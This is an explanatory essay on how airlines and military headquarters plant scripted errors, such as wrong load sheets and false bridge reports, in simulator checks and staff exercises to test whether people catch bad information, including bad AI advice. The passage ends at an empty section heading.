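# Scripted failures in flight simulator checks and military staff exercises as tests of whether people catch bad information

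## What scripted failures are and what they test

A scripted failure is a fault or piece of wrong information that organisers plan before a rehearsal and introduce at a chosen moment to see how the participants respond. Airlines use scripted failures in flight simulators to train and test crews. Military headquarters use them in staff exercises, where officers work through an imaginary operation. Exercise organisers call a single planned event, message or fault an "inject". Airline designers use the terms "event" and "event trigger", but the military word fits their planned faults equally well.

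In an airline check, two pilots might sit in a simulator that reproduces their cockpit. Before the flight they receive the usual paperwork, including a load sheet, which gives the weight of passengers, baggage and freight and its effect on the aircraft's balance. One figure is wrong by half a tonne, but the page looks normal, the totals add up and no warning light comes on. If the pilots accept the figure, they will set the trim (the adjustment that balances nose against tail) for the wrong weight and balance. In *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suggests problems of this sort that airlines can put in a scenario, including incorrect cargo loading, improper fuel loads and wrong pitch trim.

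In a military staff exercise, a brigade headquarters might have to move a column across a river. A false message arrives, apparently from a reconnaissance unit, reporting that the bridge on the planned route is intact and will carry tanks. An engineer's report from that morning, already in the headquarters log, describes a cracked pier. The organisers wrote both messages weeks earlier. The staff may compare them and send someone to inspect the bridge, or they may send the column to it.

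Catching an error, in either case, means noticing that the information is wrong and acting on that before relying on it. AeroInside's *Airnorth Regional E120 at Darwin on Aug 6th 2016* reports Australian investigators' finding that the first officer of an Embraer EMB-120 left 584 kg of baggage and freight out of the take-off trim calculation. The captain found the aircraft out of trim, corrected it, climbed away normally and only then went back to the trim sheet. The aircraft was within its weight and balance limits, and the captain recovered well. But the crew had already used the wrong number, so under this definition they did not catch the error.

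### Simulator sessions and staff exercises

The traditional simulator test for an airline pilot is the proficiency check, a graded run through required manoeuvres and emergencies. Line-oriented flight training (LOFT) is closer to the job ("the line" means scheduled flying). A full crew flies what looks like an ordinary airline flight in real time, with problems written into the scenario. LOFT is not pass or fail, but a pilot who performs poorly must correct the weakness before returning to scheduled flights.

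The line operational evaluation (LOE) is the graded version of such a session. It is the main proficiency test at US airlines that train under the Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), an alternative to the standard FAA training rules. Under AQP, the airline bases its curriculum on a systematic analysis of the job. Designers build both LOFT and LOE scenarios from event sets, which are segments that each include a trigger, possible distractions and behaviours for the instructor to look for.

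A command post exercise is the nearest military equivalent. A headquarters staff works as it would in an operation, while a computer simulation or other people stand in for the forces it commands. The exercise follows a master scenario events list (MSEL), which is a timed list of injects. A blank *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* has spaces for who delivers each inject, who receives it and what the organisers expect the recipient to do. The exercise control team releases the injects and steers the exercise, and its members who play outside agencies are often called the white cell. *A More Realistic Command Post Exercise* (Yates and McDonough, 2006) describes exercises for US Marine Corps units of battalion size and below. In these exercises, the control team activates an event while the staff is carrying out its operations order, and the event may make the commander depart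 from the original plan.

### Open failures and false information

Injects come in two kinds that people often confuse. Some are equipment failures that anyone can notice, such as an engine that stops. Others are false information that looks normal, such as a wrong weight, a false alarm, or a bad recommendation.

A crew can recognize an engine failure without doubting any of its information, because the instrument readings drop, the aircraft swings and a warning sounds. The crew still has the hard work of diagnosing the fault, choosing the right checklist, dividing the tasks and flying the aircraft. The sample winter scenario in the FAA's 2015 circular contains a hung start (an engine begins to turn but does not reach running speed) and later a severe compressor stall that the crew must manage until landing, both of which are hard to miss. A headquarters faces the same kind of inject when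 its radio network goes down or a truthful message reports the loss of a supply depot.

False information gives no such prompt. To catch it, someone has to compare it with something else, such as the passenger count or that morning's engineer report, usually without any particular reason for suspicion, so only false information tests scrutiny directly. A crew that never questions a number can still handle an engine failure perfectly, but it will take off with the wrong weight if it is given one.

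The same equipment can produce either kind of failure. An airspeed indicator fails openly if it goes blank, but gives false information if it reads twenty knots too high. A false fire alarm is false information, however loud it is, because the crew has to discover that there is no fire, and the bell does not help them do that. Silence can also mislead a crew that relies on a monitoring system to report problems, because the absence of a message then implies that all is well.

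A false inject is a fair test only if the participants can find some evidence that contradicts it. If every document and radio call gives the same wrong weight, the examiner learns nothing about the crew when they miss the error. The size of the error also matters. The FAA recommends that some scenarios include cues to a "grossly incorrect" trim setting, which is sensible training because gross errors are the ones that cause accidents on take-off. But a crew that catches a gross error may well accept a modest one, such as the 584 kg error at Darwin, which left the aircraft inside its limits.

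Paperwork before departure is a natural place for such injects. The FAA reports that trained observers on scheduled flights have found that crews deal with 40 percent of a flight's risks before take-off. A session that starts in the cruise with an engine fire leaves out those risks.

Designers can also combine the two kinds of failure by giving the crew a wrong figure while they are busy with an open failure, such as an engine failure. The engine failure then tests scrutiny indirectly, by making the wrong figure harder to catch.

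### Errors in the use of machine advice

AI advice is a recommendation, ranked list of options, plan or picture of the situation that an AI system produces for a person to accept, change or reject. Wrong advice is the same kind of failure as a wrong load sheet, rather than a stopped engine, because it normally arrives in the same format as good advice.

Researchers had names for the ways people mishandle machine output well before current AI systems existed. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. For example, a planner who used to compare three routes might now read only the one the software ranks first. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who studied the problem for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two types (Skitka, in *Automation*).

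- An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. In one of her experiments, students at a simplified flight console had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. A student who missed the gauge because the monitoring aid sent no message made an omission error.
- A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or in spite of contrary evidence. In the same experiment the aid sometimes called for a button press that the gauges contradicted, and students who pressed it made a commission error even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

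*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the same two terms to AI systems and military users. It defines a commission error more loosely than Skitka does, as any case in which a person follows incorrect directions from the automation. Skitka's stricter definition is better for judging a rehearsal. If a staff checked every source it had, found no contradiction and then followed bad advice, it was unlucky or the scriptwriter was unfair, and it makes little sense to count that as a lapse of scrutiny.

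Their starkest example, which involves no AI, is a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office. The system produced false shortfalls that looked like ordinary entries in the accounts, and it led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. The evidence against the system was substantial, but those who used its output preferred to believe that hundreds of thefts had occurred.

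People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which they discount a machine's advice even when it is good. For example, a logistics officer might see the software misjudge one convoy and then overrule its next ten forecasts, nine of which were right. Kahn and colleagues include a case in which bias against automation caused harm, involving Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system.

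A staff that distrusts the machine and rejects all its advice will avoid every planted error, so a simple count of errors avoided will make it look like the most careful staff. To tell distrust from scrutiny, the organisers have to mix sound advice with the bad and record how much of the sound advice the staff rejected.

### Rehearsal and planting in live work

A pilot's qualification may depend on the outcome of a rehearsal, as in a line operational evaluation (LOE), but no passenger's or soldier's life does. Organisers can therefore plant errors that would be lethal in operations and let them play out. They also know what was false and when it arrived, which is rarely true of a real incident, and they can give fifty crews the same wrong figure and compare the results. Afterwards, each crew can watch a recording of itself.

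The drawback of a scripted failure is that everyone knows it is a rehearsal. The FAA concedes that many pilots in these simulator sessions are "hypervigilant in their search for cues" because they expect events that would surprise them on a scheduled flight.

Some organisations plant errors in live work instead. Companies send their own employees fake phishing emails, and airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. The people being tested are doing their normal job with their usual workload and attention, so catching an error there is much better evidence about ordinary practice than catching one in a simulator.

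But planting errors in real work is safe only where someone can withdraw them before they do damage. The X-ray software can reveal the fake weapon as soon as the screener has decided about the bag. Nobody can responsibly put a false weight on a passenger flight's load sheet and wait to see whether the captain notices, and a false bridge report in a real operation would send vehicles onto an unsafe bridge. Planting errors can also do slower harm, because once a staff knows that some of its reports are planted, an officer may mistake a true but surprising report for another test.

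Aviation partly solves this problem with line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on scheduled flights and record what the crew does, in confidence and without consequences for the pilots. The observers plant no errors, so they put nobody at risk, but they also can't control what goes wrong. If the crew and the observer both miss a false figure, it doesn't appear in the data. Because the total number of errors is unknown, nobody can calculate what share of them the crew caught.

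### How the two practices developed

LOFT dates from the mid-1970s, when airlines wanted training that resembled real flights more closely than a series of separate manoeuvres did. According to *Line-oriented flight training*, Northwest Airlines needed an exemption from FAA rules that made simulator training stereotyped. The airline then had pilots with current line experience write the scenarios.

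The FAA issued its first guidance, *Line-Oriented Flight Training Programs*, on 24 May 1978. In it, the agency admitted that the items in its own proficiency check had become so fixed over the years that the pilot under test knew "exactly what is coming". Such a check can measure whether a pilot is able to fly an engine-out approach, but not whether he would notice a problem he wasn't expecting.

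The FAA allowed airlines to substitute a LOFT course for some proficiency checks, under conditions meant to preserve surprise and realism. An airline had to prepare at least four scenarios for two-person crews and six for three-person crews, so that nobody got the same one at the next session. The instructor could not freeze the simulator or comment during the flight, and a fault lasted for the rest of the flight segment unless the crew corrected it. The FAA's *Line-Oriented Flight Training Programs* (1981) replaced the first circular, which set these conditions, and kept the substitution. Simulators were improving over the same years. According to the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program (AQP)*, the agency took up both simulator hardware and the redesign of training in 1975, and addressed the hardware first, in its 1980 Advanced Simulation Plan.

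Grading came later, with the AQP. By November 1994 a working group of the Air Transport Association (ATA), the US airlines' trade body, had written a method for designing both graded and ungraded sessions. The ATA's *Line Operational Simulations* (1994) attributes at least 70 percent of airline accidents and incidents over the previous twenty years to weaknesses in crew coordination, workload management and decision making. The group concluded that the fixed package of manoeuvres tested only some of the skills pilots need, and it reserved formal evaluation for the LOE. The FAA's 2015 circular, which the agency still lists as active, reuses much of the group's text.

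The military practice is harder to date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Training Manual for the Armed Forces of the United States* (1996) includes an appendix on the levels of MSEL items, which indicates that scripted lists were already routine in US joint exercises (those that involve more than one armed service) and must have begun earlier. The Joint Chiefs also wanted exercise conditions to represent the worst-case assumptions of the actual war plans, an aim close to the airlines' wish for realistic flights.

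Airlines used scripted failures to train crews to work well together, and the Joint Chiefs used them to prepare headquarters for war. Neither set out to measure how people treat advice from a machine, but both produced a working method for giving professionals false information and watching what they do with it. An organiser could use that method now to slip a bad AI recommendation into a simulator session or an exercise's events list. If people catch a planted error in rehearsal, what can we infer about how they handle AI advice at work?

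## How an airline simulator scenario is written and flown

The scenario around a planted error affects how much the error reveals about a crew. The FAA's 2015 circular AC 120-35D, which is guidance and not law, describes a five-step method for US airlines to build scenarios: set objectives, search for real incidents that would exercise them, turn the incidents into event sets, test the scenario and obtain approval, and train the instructors. The FAA accepts that other methods may work as well and asks only that an airline use a disciplined one.

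### From objectives to approval

The design team first chooses the session's objectives. Some are technical, such as a take-off in winter conditions. Others concern crew resource management (CRM), the use of all available people, equipment and information to keep a flight safe. An airline that has had trouble on icy runways would put an icy runway in the scenario. For each skill, the team also needs a behaviour that an instructor can see or hear. "Good workload management" is too vague to observe, so the instructor might listen for the captain to say which task comes first.

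The team then looks for incidents that called for those skills. It searches NASA's database of anonymised safety reports, the airline's own pilot reports, and the data that aircraft record on routine flights. According to the FAA, airlines commonly base next year's scenarios on last year's pilot reports. This makes the scenarios believable but also biases them towards errors that somebody noticed.

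Next, the team rewrites the incidents as event sets and joins them into a flight. Instructors, check pilots, managers and FAA inspectors rate each listed behaviour from 1 to 5 for its importance in judging the crew. The team uses the ratings to shorten the list, so the instructor has only a few things to watch for at a time.

At least two crews then fly the draft, if possible with the airline's FAA inspector. They fill in the same rating forms, and the FAA notes that they often disagree with the experts about which behaviours matter. The team revises the script in response. Two crews are enough to show whether the flight runs smoothly and the radio calls make sense, but they tell the team very little about how hard a planted error is to catch. If half of all crews would catch it, there is a one in four chance that both trial crews miss it and a one in four chance that both catch it.

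The airline submits the finished LOFT or LOE scenario to its inspector, along with the objectives. The detailed script is optional, so an inspector can approve a scenario without reading the exact lines that contain a false figure. The instructors then train on the final version, sometimes with recordings of the trial flights. Once the scenario is in use, the airline collects comments from instructors and crews.

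### Triggers, distractors and supporting events

An event set usually covers one phase of the flight, such as the taxi or the cruise. Its trigger is the condition that starts the problem. Designers add distractors to draw the crew's attention away from the problem. Supporting events are mostly routine for that phase, and they give the crew more to do and the instructor more to observe.

In the FAA's sample winter flight, the trigger is an engine that hangs during the start. The crew already has to plan the de-icing and choose an airport where it could land soon after take-off if the weather prevented a return, and this planning provides the supporting events.

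A very disruptive trigger, such as an engine fire, may need no distractor because it already takes all the crew's attention. A false figure needs a distractor more than most triggers do. A crew that might read a load sheet twice when nothing else is happening will probably read it only once when a controller is on the radio and the departure time is approaching.

For each event set, the script gives the phase of flight, the radio frequency, the words of each call, the key events and the expected actions. It must also allow for unexpected actions. For example, if the crew decides to divert when the designers expected it to continue, the instructor must be able to run the rest of the flight from there.

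### Simple and complex problems

The FAA distinguishes simple problems from complex ones, which the ATA working group credited to Lauber and Foushee's 1981 work. A simple problem has no further effect on the flight once the crew has diagnosed and corrected it. The hung start is an example, because the engine starts on the second attempt and the flight continues as planned.

No checklist can fix a complex problem, so the crew has to manage it for the rest of the flight. In the sample scenario, a severe compressor stall begins during cruise. The crew has to decide where to land, fly the descent and approach on one engine, and prepare the cabin for a possible evacuation.

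Some written procedures contain a fault without ending it. For example, a procedure may require the crew to keep watching a temperature that has entered its caution range. The FAA expects such problems to need more crew resource management skill than lowering the landing gear by hand, which a written procedure fully covers. Problems without any written procedure, such as choosing another airport when weather closes the destination, require the most discussion.

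The FAA warns against using too many simple problems. If one fault occurs before engine start, another during it and a third on the taxiway, the crew stops believing the flight is realistic. Designers should also avoid overloading the crew or writing a problem so severe that it ends in a crash.

This classification is hard to apply to false information because it depends on what happens after the crew diagnoses the problem. A wrong load sheet is a simple problem if the crew finds the error at the gate, where a corrected sheet fixes it. If they miss the error, the wrong weight can affect the crew's calculations all the way to landing.

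Difficulty scores have a similar weakness. One airline scores events from 1 to 5, with a normal descent at 1, missing paperwork on the ground at 2, a runway change at 3 and wind shear at 5. Designers add up the scores and swap events until the total falls within a range such as 35 to 45. These examples seem to reflect how hard an event is to handle, so a wrong number that takes a minute to correct might score low even if nine crews in ten missed it. Designers who plant false information need a separate estimate of how hard it is to notice, and would need many more than two trial crews to get one.

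### The session

A LOFT session provides at least four hours of training, including preparation for the flight. The instructor, whom the FAA calls a facilitator, first explains the objectives and the rules. During the flight the facilitator is treated as absent and speaks only as someone the crew could reach on a real flight, such as a controller, dispatcher, mechanic or member of the cabin crew. The FAA reports that facilitators commonly fail to convince crews to treat them as absent, which makes the simulation less realistic later.

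The pilots receive the papers they would get for a scheduled flight, including the flight plan, weather reports, loading and fuel instructions and the maintenance log. The FAA has found that careless paperwork can destroy the illusion of a real flight. Routinely giving crews complete paperwork also helps to hide a planted figure, because a crew used to a single summary page in the simulator would wonder why it had received a full load sheet.

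The crew then flies in real time, including stretches when nothing happens. In recurrent LOFT, the version for pilots already qualified on the aircraft, the facilitator may speed up an uneventful cruise but still may not interrupt to teach. If the crew makes a mistake, the flight continues, because the FAA regards detecting and correcting errors as a skill pilots should practise. The pilots can use any help they would have on a real flight. For example, they may call the company to check a figure, so the facilitator needs an answer ready.

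The crew leads the debriefing. The facilitator asks the pilots for their own account first, plays short parts of any recording, and avoids lecturing. The FAA recommends destroying the recording afterwards. This probably makes pilots more willing to be recorded, but an airline that later wants to know why six crews missed the same figure will have only the facilitators' notes.

### LOFT, LOE and the proficiency check

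In LOFT the facilitator takes notes only to help with the debriefing. An LOE is the same kind of uninterrupted flight, but the facilitator becomes an evaluator who compares the crew's performance with criteria for success and failure that the designers wrote for each event set. In the sample winter scenario, a crew fails the departure if it has not prepared for the steeply rising ground near the airport.

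The LOE briefing could reveal false information planted in the scenario. The FAA says that most airlines use the briefing to question the pilots about operational issues in the coming scenario, such as the visibility they need for take-off. If the scenario contained a wrong load sheet, asking the pilots about load sheets would almost give the error away.

A wrong load sheet does not fit naturally into the traditional proficiency check, because the evaluator grades how the pilot flies each manoeuvre, not whether the pilot questioned the figures beforehand.

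### Wrong information among the FAA's suggestions

The FAA suggests using wrong fuel loads, cargo loading and trim settings, which can come to light at different times. The crew must correct an improper fuel load before departure. It may find incorrect loading in the paperwork or notice it from how the aircraft behaves. A wrong trim setting can appear without warning during the take-off run and make the crew abandon the take-off. The scored events also include an unreliable speed indication, at level 3.

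The FAA recommends that cargo airlines give pilots more specific practice in recognizing the signs of badly loaded cargo or cargo that shifts during taxi or take-off. This practice takes place in special purpose operational training, where the instructor may stop the simulator to teach. Pilots can learn the signs this way, but a session about shifting cargo cannot test whether they would suspect the problem unprompted.

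The FAA's suggestions for the flight management system, the computer that holds the route and performance data, include partial or complete loss of the system and operation in alternate modes. Loss of the computer is usually obvious to the crew. A computer that keeps working but displays a plausible, wrong route would be more like bad AI advice, but the FAA does not mention this case.

For scenarios about automation, the FAA asks designers to consider how the two pilots divide the work, how different levels of automation affect their awareness, and how well they handle a changed clearance. Designers should also consider whether the pilots can recognise an automation failure, such as a failed autopilot or autothrottle, and fly manually if necessary. This skill is related to questioning a machine's recommendation, but the remedy is easier because pilots can disconnect an autopilot they distrust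 and fly by hand. If they distrust a recommended diversion airport, they still have to work out which airport would be better.

### A constructed example

In this invented example, a twin-engine airliner is due to leave with 128 passengers. Shortly before departure, 20 people from a cancelled flight join it, and the dispatcher orders another 1,200 kg of fuel because the weather at the destination is getting worse. The crew receives a revised flight plan, but their load sheet predates both changes.

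| | Load sheet | Actually on board |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aircraft, crew and catering | 42,500 kg | 42,500 kg |
| Passengers and bags, at 95 kg each | 12,160 kg (128 people) | 14,060 kg (148 people) |
| Fuel at take-off | 7,400 kg | 8,600 kg |
| Take-off weight | 62,060 kg | 65,160 kg |

The sheet adds up correctly and its total is within the aircraft's limits, but it understates the weight by 3,100 kg, or about 5 percent. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the speed needed for take-off rises with the square root of weight. The crew's take-off speeds would be about 2.5 percent too low. At 140 knots that is an error of three or four knots, which is too small to look odd.

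The trigger is the arrival of the load sheet. Two minutes later the facilitator, playing the controller, reports a wind change and assigns a shorter runway. This distractor works well because the crew has to repeat its take-off calculation and will probably take the weight from the sheet again. The supporting events are the routine fuel check and a call from the cabin.

The crew receives the evidence against the sheet in separate pieces. The revised flight plan and the fuel gauges both show 8,600 kg of fuel. A flight attendant, played by the facilitator, reports 148 passengers on board. The pilots enter the sheet's weight without fuel, 54,660 kg, into the flight management system, which adds the fuel in the tanks and displays 63,260 kg. That is 1,200 kg more than the total on the sheet, but no warning sounds.

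In a clear catch, the first officer hears "148", looks at the sheet and tells the captain that the numbers don't match. The captain calls the dispatcher, who sends a corrected sheet. The crew then enters the new weight and recalculates speeds and trim for the new runway before taking off. The crew has not caught the error if the first officer only remarks that the aircraft seems light and the captain says it's probably fine, or if they notice during the take-off run that the aircraft is slow to lift.

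A crew could also catch only part of the error. It might notice the fuel difference, add 1,200 kg by hand and leave with an aircraft that is still 1,900 kg heavier than the crew thinks. The script should state how the evaluator records a partial catch.

The script also has to name the right behaviour. The FAA gives "communicates Weight and Balance (W&B) for passenger count" as an example of a precise, observable result for the second in command. Such wording makes grading much less subjective, but a first officer could satisfy it by clearly reading "128" aloud from the false sheet. In this example, the evaluator should listen for whether the first officer compares the sheet with the cabin count.

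If the crew misses the error, the flight continues, so the designers should choose a runway long enough for a safe take-off at the true weight, even with the wrong speeds. The error can come up again when the crew calculates its landing speed.

There are several places where the script could give the error away, or make it impossible to find:

- **The sheet itself.** If it has an unusual layout or lacks its normal reference number, the crew may become suspicious of the document without having checked a single figure.
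- **The passenger count.** If the facilitator repeats it when the pilots don't react, that is a hint. The count should come once, in the usual words, and also in sessions where the sheet is correct.
- **The dispatcher's answer.** Some crews will ask out of habit whether they have the final load sheet. An honest dispatcher would check and send the correction, so the crew would get the right weight without having noticed anything wrong. The designers have to decide whether this counts as a catch. It probably should, since the same habit would protect a real flight, but the evaluator should record it separately.
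- **The simulator settings.** The operator must load the true weight and fuel. If the operator loads the false fuel figure, the gauges will agree with the sheet and one of the clues will disappear.

### Fair grading and surprise

The FAA requires airlines to script graded scenarios closely enough to give everyone a standardised experience. Otherwise, a pilot could pass or fail because of how an evaluator happened to present the problem. Pilots who know the scenario in advance are also not taking the same test as those who don't, so the FAA asks airlines to update scenarios at least once a year and says that pilots should not normally get an identical one twice.

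The FAA suggests reconciling these aims by having the facilitator change the departure or arrival airport, or by writing branches into the script. With branches, the crew may know that it could face one of three electrical emergencies, but not which one. The FAA wants the branches to be similar in difficulty.

The most flexible arrangement uses two complete scenarios, A and B, with matching event sets. The aircraft is in the same configuration in both scenarios wherever one event set ends and the next begins, so one crew can fly AAAAAA and another ABABAB. Six event sets with two versions each give 64 possible flights, but the facilitator has to learn only two scenarios. The FAA can also approve LOE event sets individually, and the airline can then recombine them without further approval.

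Those 64 flights contain only 12 event sets, though, and a pilot whose colleagues have flown both scenarios could hear about all of them. Advance knowledge weakens false injects more than open failures. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail still has to fly the aircraft on the remaining one, but a pilot who knows that the load sheet is wrong no longer has to notice the error, which is most of what the inject tests.

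Equally difficult scenarios are also harder to arrange. An airline might swap the wrong load sheet for a wrong fuel order and consider them equivalent because both take one call to correct, but the swap is unfair if twice as many crews notice the fuel error.

The Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore (CAAS) allows more variation in ungraded sessions. Its *Guidelines for the Design and Implementation of Line Oriented Flight Training (LOFT)* (2018) let an airline submit a menu of flight situations and conditions and select from it at random, instead of submitting fixed scenarios. If the selection produces an unusually hard scenario, a pilot's record doesn't suffer in LOFT, but the scenario would be harder to justify in an LOE, which is graded.

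### European evidence-based training

European airlines can use evidence-based training (EBT), which bases training topics on data about accidents, incidents and pilot performance. Flight Safety Foundation's *Evolution in Training* explains that crews meet fewer emergencies because modern aircraft are so reliable, and that traditional scenarios built around technical failures may no longer meet the industry's needs. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, published its *Manual of Evidence-Based Training* in 2013, and a standards reseller lists it as superseded by a new edition on 8 April 2026.

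The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides an EBT programme into three phases in its *AMC and GM to Part-ORO of Regulation (EU) No 965/2012*: evaluation, manoeuvres training and scenario-based training. According to EASA's notes on the definitions, the evaluation identifies each pilot's weaknesses, and the later training concentrates on any below the minimum standard. Pilots complete at least two modules in 12 months, more than three months apart, and cover the set topics over three years.

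EASA gives airlines considerable freedom over what happens in the simulator. Its *AMC7 ORO.FC232 EBT programme assessment and training topics* (2021) and the accompanying guidance usually give several example scenario elements for each topic. The airline uses at least one and may write its own to suit its operation. EASA also allows for scenarios in which a pilot makes an error on purpose, and asks airlines to ensure that this does not teach bad habits. Such a scenario could test whether the other pilot questions a colleague, not just a document.

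EASA mainly standardises the grading. In a presentation on the programme, EASA (2021) describes nine competencies, each graded from 1 to 5, and instructors who train to give the same grade for the same performance. In the FAA's event sets, the instructor focuses on a few behaviours that the designers chose in advance. EASA also identifies the competencies most critical to each scenario, but it tells the instructor to assess every competency that the pilots display.

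The European approach makes it easier to keep crews from predicting the planted error, because an airline can change the error without changing the grading scale. It is less suited to measuring how often crews catch a particular error. Two pilots might both receive a 3 for situation awareness when one was given a false load sheet and the other faced an unexpected go-around (an abandoned landing). To measure how often crews catch the load sheet error, an airline would have to give every crew the same sheet and record the results separately from the grades.

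## How a military staff exercise is scripted and controlled

In an airline simulator, one instructor can play everyone the crew talks to. A brigade headquarters may have dozens of people on shift, receiving reports from many units and agencies at once, so the organisers need a second staff to produce those reports. That staff needs a written list of injects to keep the reports consistent.

### Who does what

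In the headquarters under training, the intelligence section assesses the enemy, the operations section writes orders and the logistics section moves fuel. Ideally the officers see only what they would see in a real operation.

In exercise control, a director decides what the exercise is for and settles disputes, and the manager of the master scenario events list (MSEL) tells people when to release each inject, a scripted event or message. The white cell might play a neighbouring government, an aid agency or the press.

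Response cells play the units that the headquarters commands. If the brigade orders a battalion to move, a few officers in a response cell acknowledge the order, work out what would happen and report back as the battalion would. The opposing force plays the enemy. In some exercises it follows the script, and in others it has its own commander, who is free to try to win.

Observers sit with the staff and write down what it does. In many exercises they also coach, which can conflict with using an inject as a test, because a coach who sees an officer overlook a report will want to point it out.

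All these people need the same account of what is really happening in the imaginary war, which organisers call the "ground truth". The State of Oregon's *Controller/Evaluator Handbook*, a template for civil emergency exercises, has a section for it, followed by lists of the main events and the key actions expected of the players. A shared ground truth matters more when the exercise includes false information, because an officer in a response cell who believes a false report that a bridge is standing may tell the headquarters that his vehicles have just crossed it.

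### One inject from start to finish

In this version of the river-crossing example, an aerial image is the evidence against the false report. The brigade must have a tank battalion on the far bank by noon. The northern bridge is 20 km from the battalion's assembly area, and the southern bridge is 45 km away by a different road. The column moves at 15 km an hour. The enemy destroyed the northern bridge during the night.

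The organisers start with the training objective that the staff should check reports about the route against its other sources before ordering a move. They then find a point in the story where a wrong report would matter and write an MSEL entry for it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 47 |
| Release time | Day 2, 06:40 |
| Sender | Reconnaissance troop, played by a response cell |
| Channel | Text message on the brigade's reporting network |
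| Recipient | Duty officer, intelligence section |
| Content | Northern bridge intact, no damage seen, will carry tanks |
| Ground truth | Enemy destroyed the centre span at 03:10 |
| Contrary evidence | Drone image taken at 05:30, in the brigade's imagery folder since 06:00 |
| Expected action | Intelligence compares the message with the image and tells operations that the bridge is down before the 08:30 order to move |
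| If the staff misses it | Leading tanks reach the river at 09:50 and find the gap |

A false report is a fair test only if its entry includes the rows for ground truth and contrary evidence. An entry for an open failure, such as the loss of a supply depot, could omit both.

The order of the reports also matters. A bridge with no centre span at 05:30 is very unlikely to be standing at 06:40, so the staff can't reasonably assume that the newer report replaces the older image. If the image showed an intact bridge and the later message reported it destroyed, both could be true and there would be no error to catch.

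Before 06:40, a controller checks that the image is in the folder and that the intelligence section can open it. The MSEL manager then tells the response cell to send the message. Someone in the cell also needs an answer ready in case the duty officer asks how the troop inspected the bridge. It might be that the troop looked from two kilometres away, in mist, and could see only the near end.

If the staff catches the error, the duty officer compares the two sources and warns the operations section, which sends the column south. It leaves at 08:30 and arrives at 11:30, half an hour before the deadline. If the staff misses the error, the column reaches the broken bridge at 09:50. Even if it turns round at once, it does not get back to the assembly area until 11:10 or reach the southern bridge until 14:10.

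In a third outcome, common enough in any large office, the duty officer spots the conflict and logs it, but nobody tells operations. The graders need a rule for scoring this case, because one officer noticed the error but the headquarters still sent its tanks to a broken bridge.

The control team also has to record what happened. US Joint Forces Command, which ran experiments for all the armed services, gave its controllers a shared electronic log for a series of urban warfare experiments. According to *Experiment Control Objects (ECOs), C2 for the Control Team* (2006), each entry held its author, location, time, category, comments and any information the controllers were to give the players. Controllers saw one another's entries instantly on a map, and the command kept the log for assessment during and after the experiments.

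For the bridge inject, such a log should record when the message arrived, who opened the image and what the intelligence section told the operations section. The final route alone doesn't show whether anyone caught the error, because the operations section may have chosen the southern bridge, and so avoided the gap, only because the northern road was crowded.

Exercises also contain many unplanned contradictions, such as when a response cell misreads a map or a controller forgets to update an overlay. An officer who has been through several exercises may see that the message and the image disagree, assume that exercise control has made a mistake, and ring control to ask which one to use, which he could not do in an operation. The controller has to answer in role, because any other answer ends the test. A staff that is used to sloppy exercises may not even ask.

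### Planned and dynamic injects

Inject 47 is a planned inject, because the organisers write it before the exercise. Controllers write dynamic injects during the exercise, usually because the staff has done something the script did not allow for. For instance, if the brigade sends an engineer patrol to look at the northern bridge, a controller has to write the patrol's report and deliver it at the right time, and the report has to describe a destroyed span.

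Dynamic injects keep an exercise believable, but they are a risky way to introduce false information. Suppose the staff chooses the southern bridge before 06:40 for its own reasons. The false message about the northern bridge is now harmless, and a controller might be tempted to send one about the southern bridge instead. The controller would then have to create a new ground truth, put a new image in the folder before the message arrived, and tell the response cells about the change. A controller who improvises all this in ten minutes may leave the staff with no evidence against the report, or with two contradictory images.

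Changing the false report for each brigade also makes the results harder to compare, as it does with airline crews. If the organisers want to know how many staffs would catch the error, they should keep a second planned inject in reserve, with its own evidence, and release it if the first becomes irrelevant.

### Scripts and simulations

A script lists the events that controllers introduce, but not the results of the staff's orders. In a purely script-driven exercise, a controller estimates those results, such as how far a column gets, how much fuel it burns and how many tanks it loses. Yates and McDonough argue that the value of such exercises therefore depends largely on the experience of the control team and the manager of the master scenario events list (MSEL). They add that even experienced controllers with a meticulous MSEL can't make an exercise realistic enough for some kinds of staff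 decision.

Yates and McDonough's remedy is computer simulation. They say the Marine Corps began using combat models in the late 1970s to exercise its largest staffs. The first model calculated movement rates, weapons effects and the range at which sensors would detect a unit, and it worked out losses from probabilities instead of a controller's judgement or a roll of the dice. Its successor can represent up to ten sides, each friendly, neutral or hostile to the others, and tracks fuel, ammunition and water, which would be very laborious to calculate by hand. They also describe a smaller program that runs on a laptop, so a unit can hold a simulation-driven exercise in its own headquarters. This program can send its results to the staff's ordinary command computers, which lets key officers work with the equipment they would use in an operation.

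This is plausible, but it is the opinion of two practitioners, who don't compare staffs trained with a script to staffs trained with a simulation.

The Strategy Bridge's *Train Like You Fight and the Command Post Exercise* instead objects to scripts because they lack a live opponent. It compares the average command post exercise to a platoon attack against a plastic target that pops up on a timer. The target appears whatever the platoon does, so the platoon learns nothing about the quality of its plan. A headquarters that faces only timed messages has the same problem, and a bigger computer model won't solve it unless somebody on the other side can react.

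Yates and McDonough nevertheless want to keep the MSEL. Combat models handle movement and firepower well, but they barely cover events such as a confrontation with an angry mayor or a crowd gathering outside a food depot. Yates and McDonough find it more practical to script such events, which often call for explaining the force's intentions and sending supplies. They also want people with real experience to check the simulation's results, because even a capable model can produce an unrealistic outcome.

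The case for a script is strong when an exercise includes planted errors. An opponent free to choose its own moves might never send a misleading report about a bridge, or might send one when no decision depends on it. With a script, the organisers can give each staff the same false report at the same time, with the same evidence against it.

A simulation can even spoil the test if it feeds the staff's map directly. The map may then show the northern bridge as destroyed, and the officers will learn the truth without comparing anything. Someone on the control staff therefore has to decide what the feed shows. It is probably best to script the false report and use the simulation to calculate what happens to the tanks.

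### Millennium Challenge 2002

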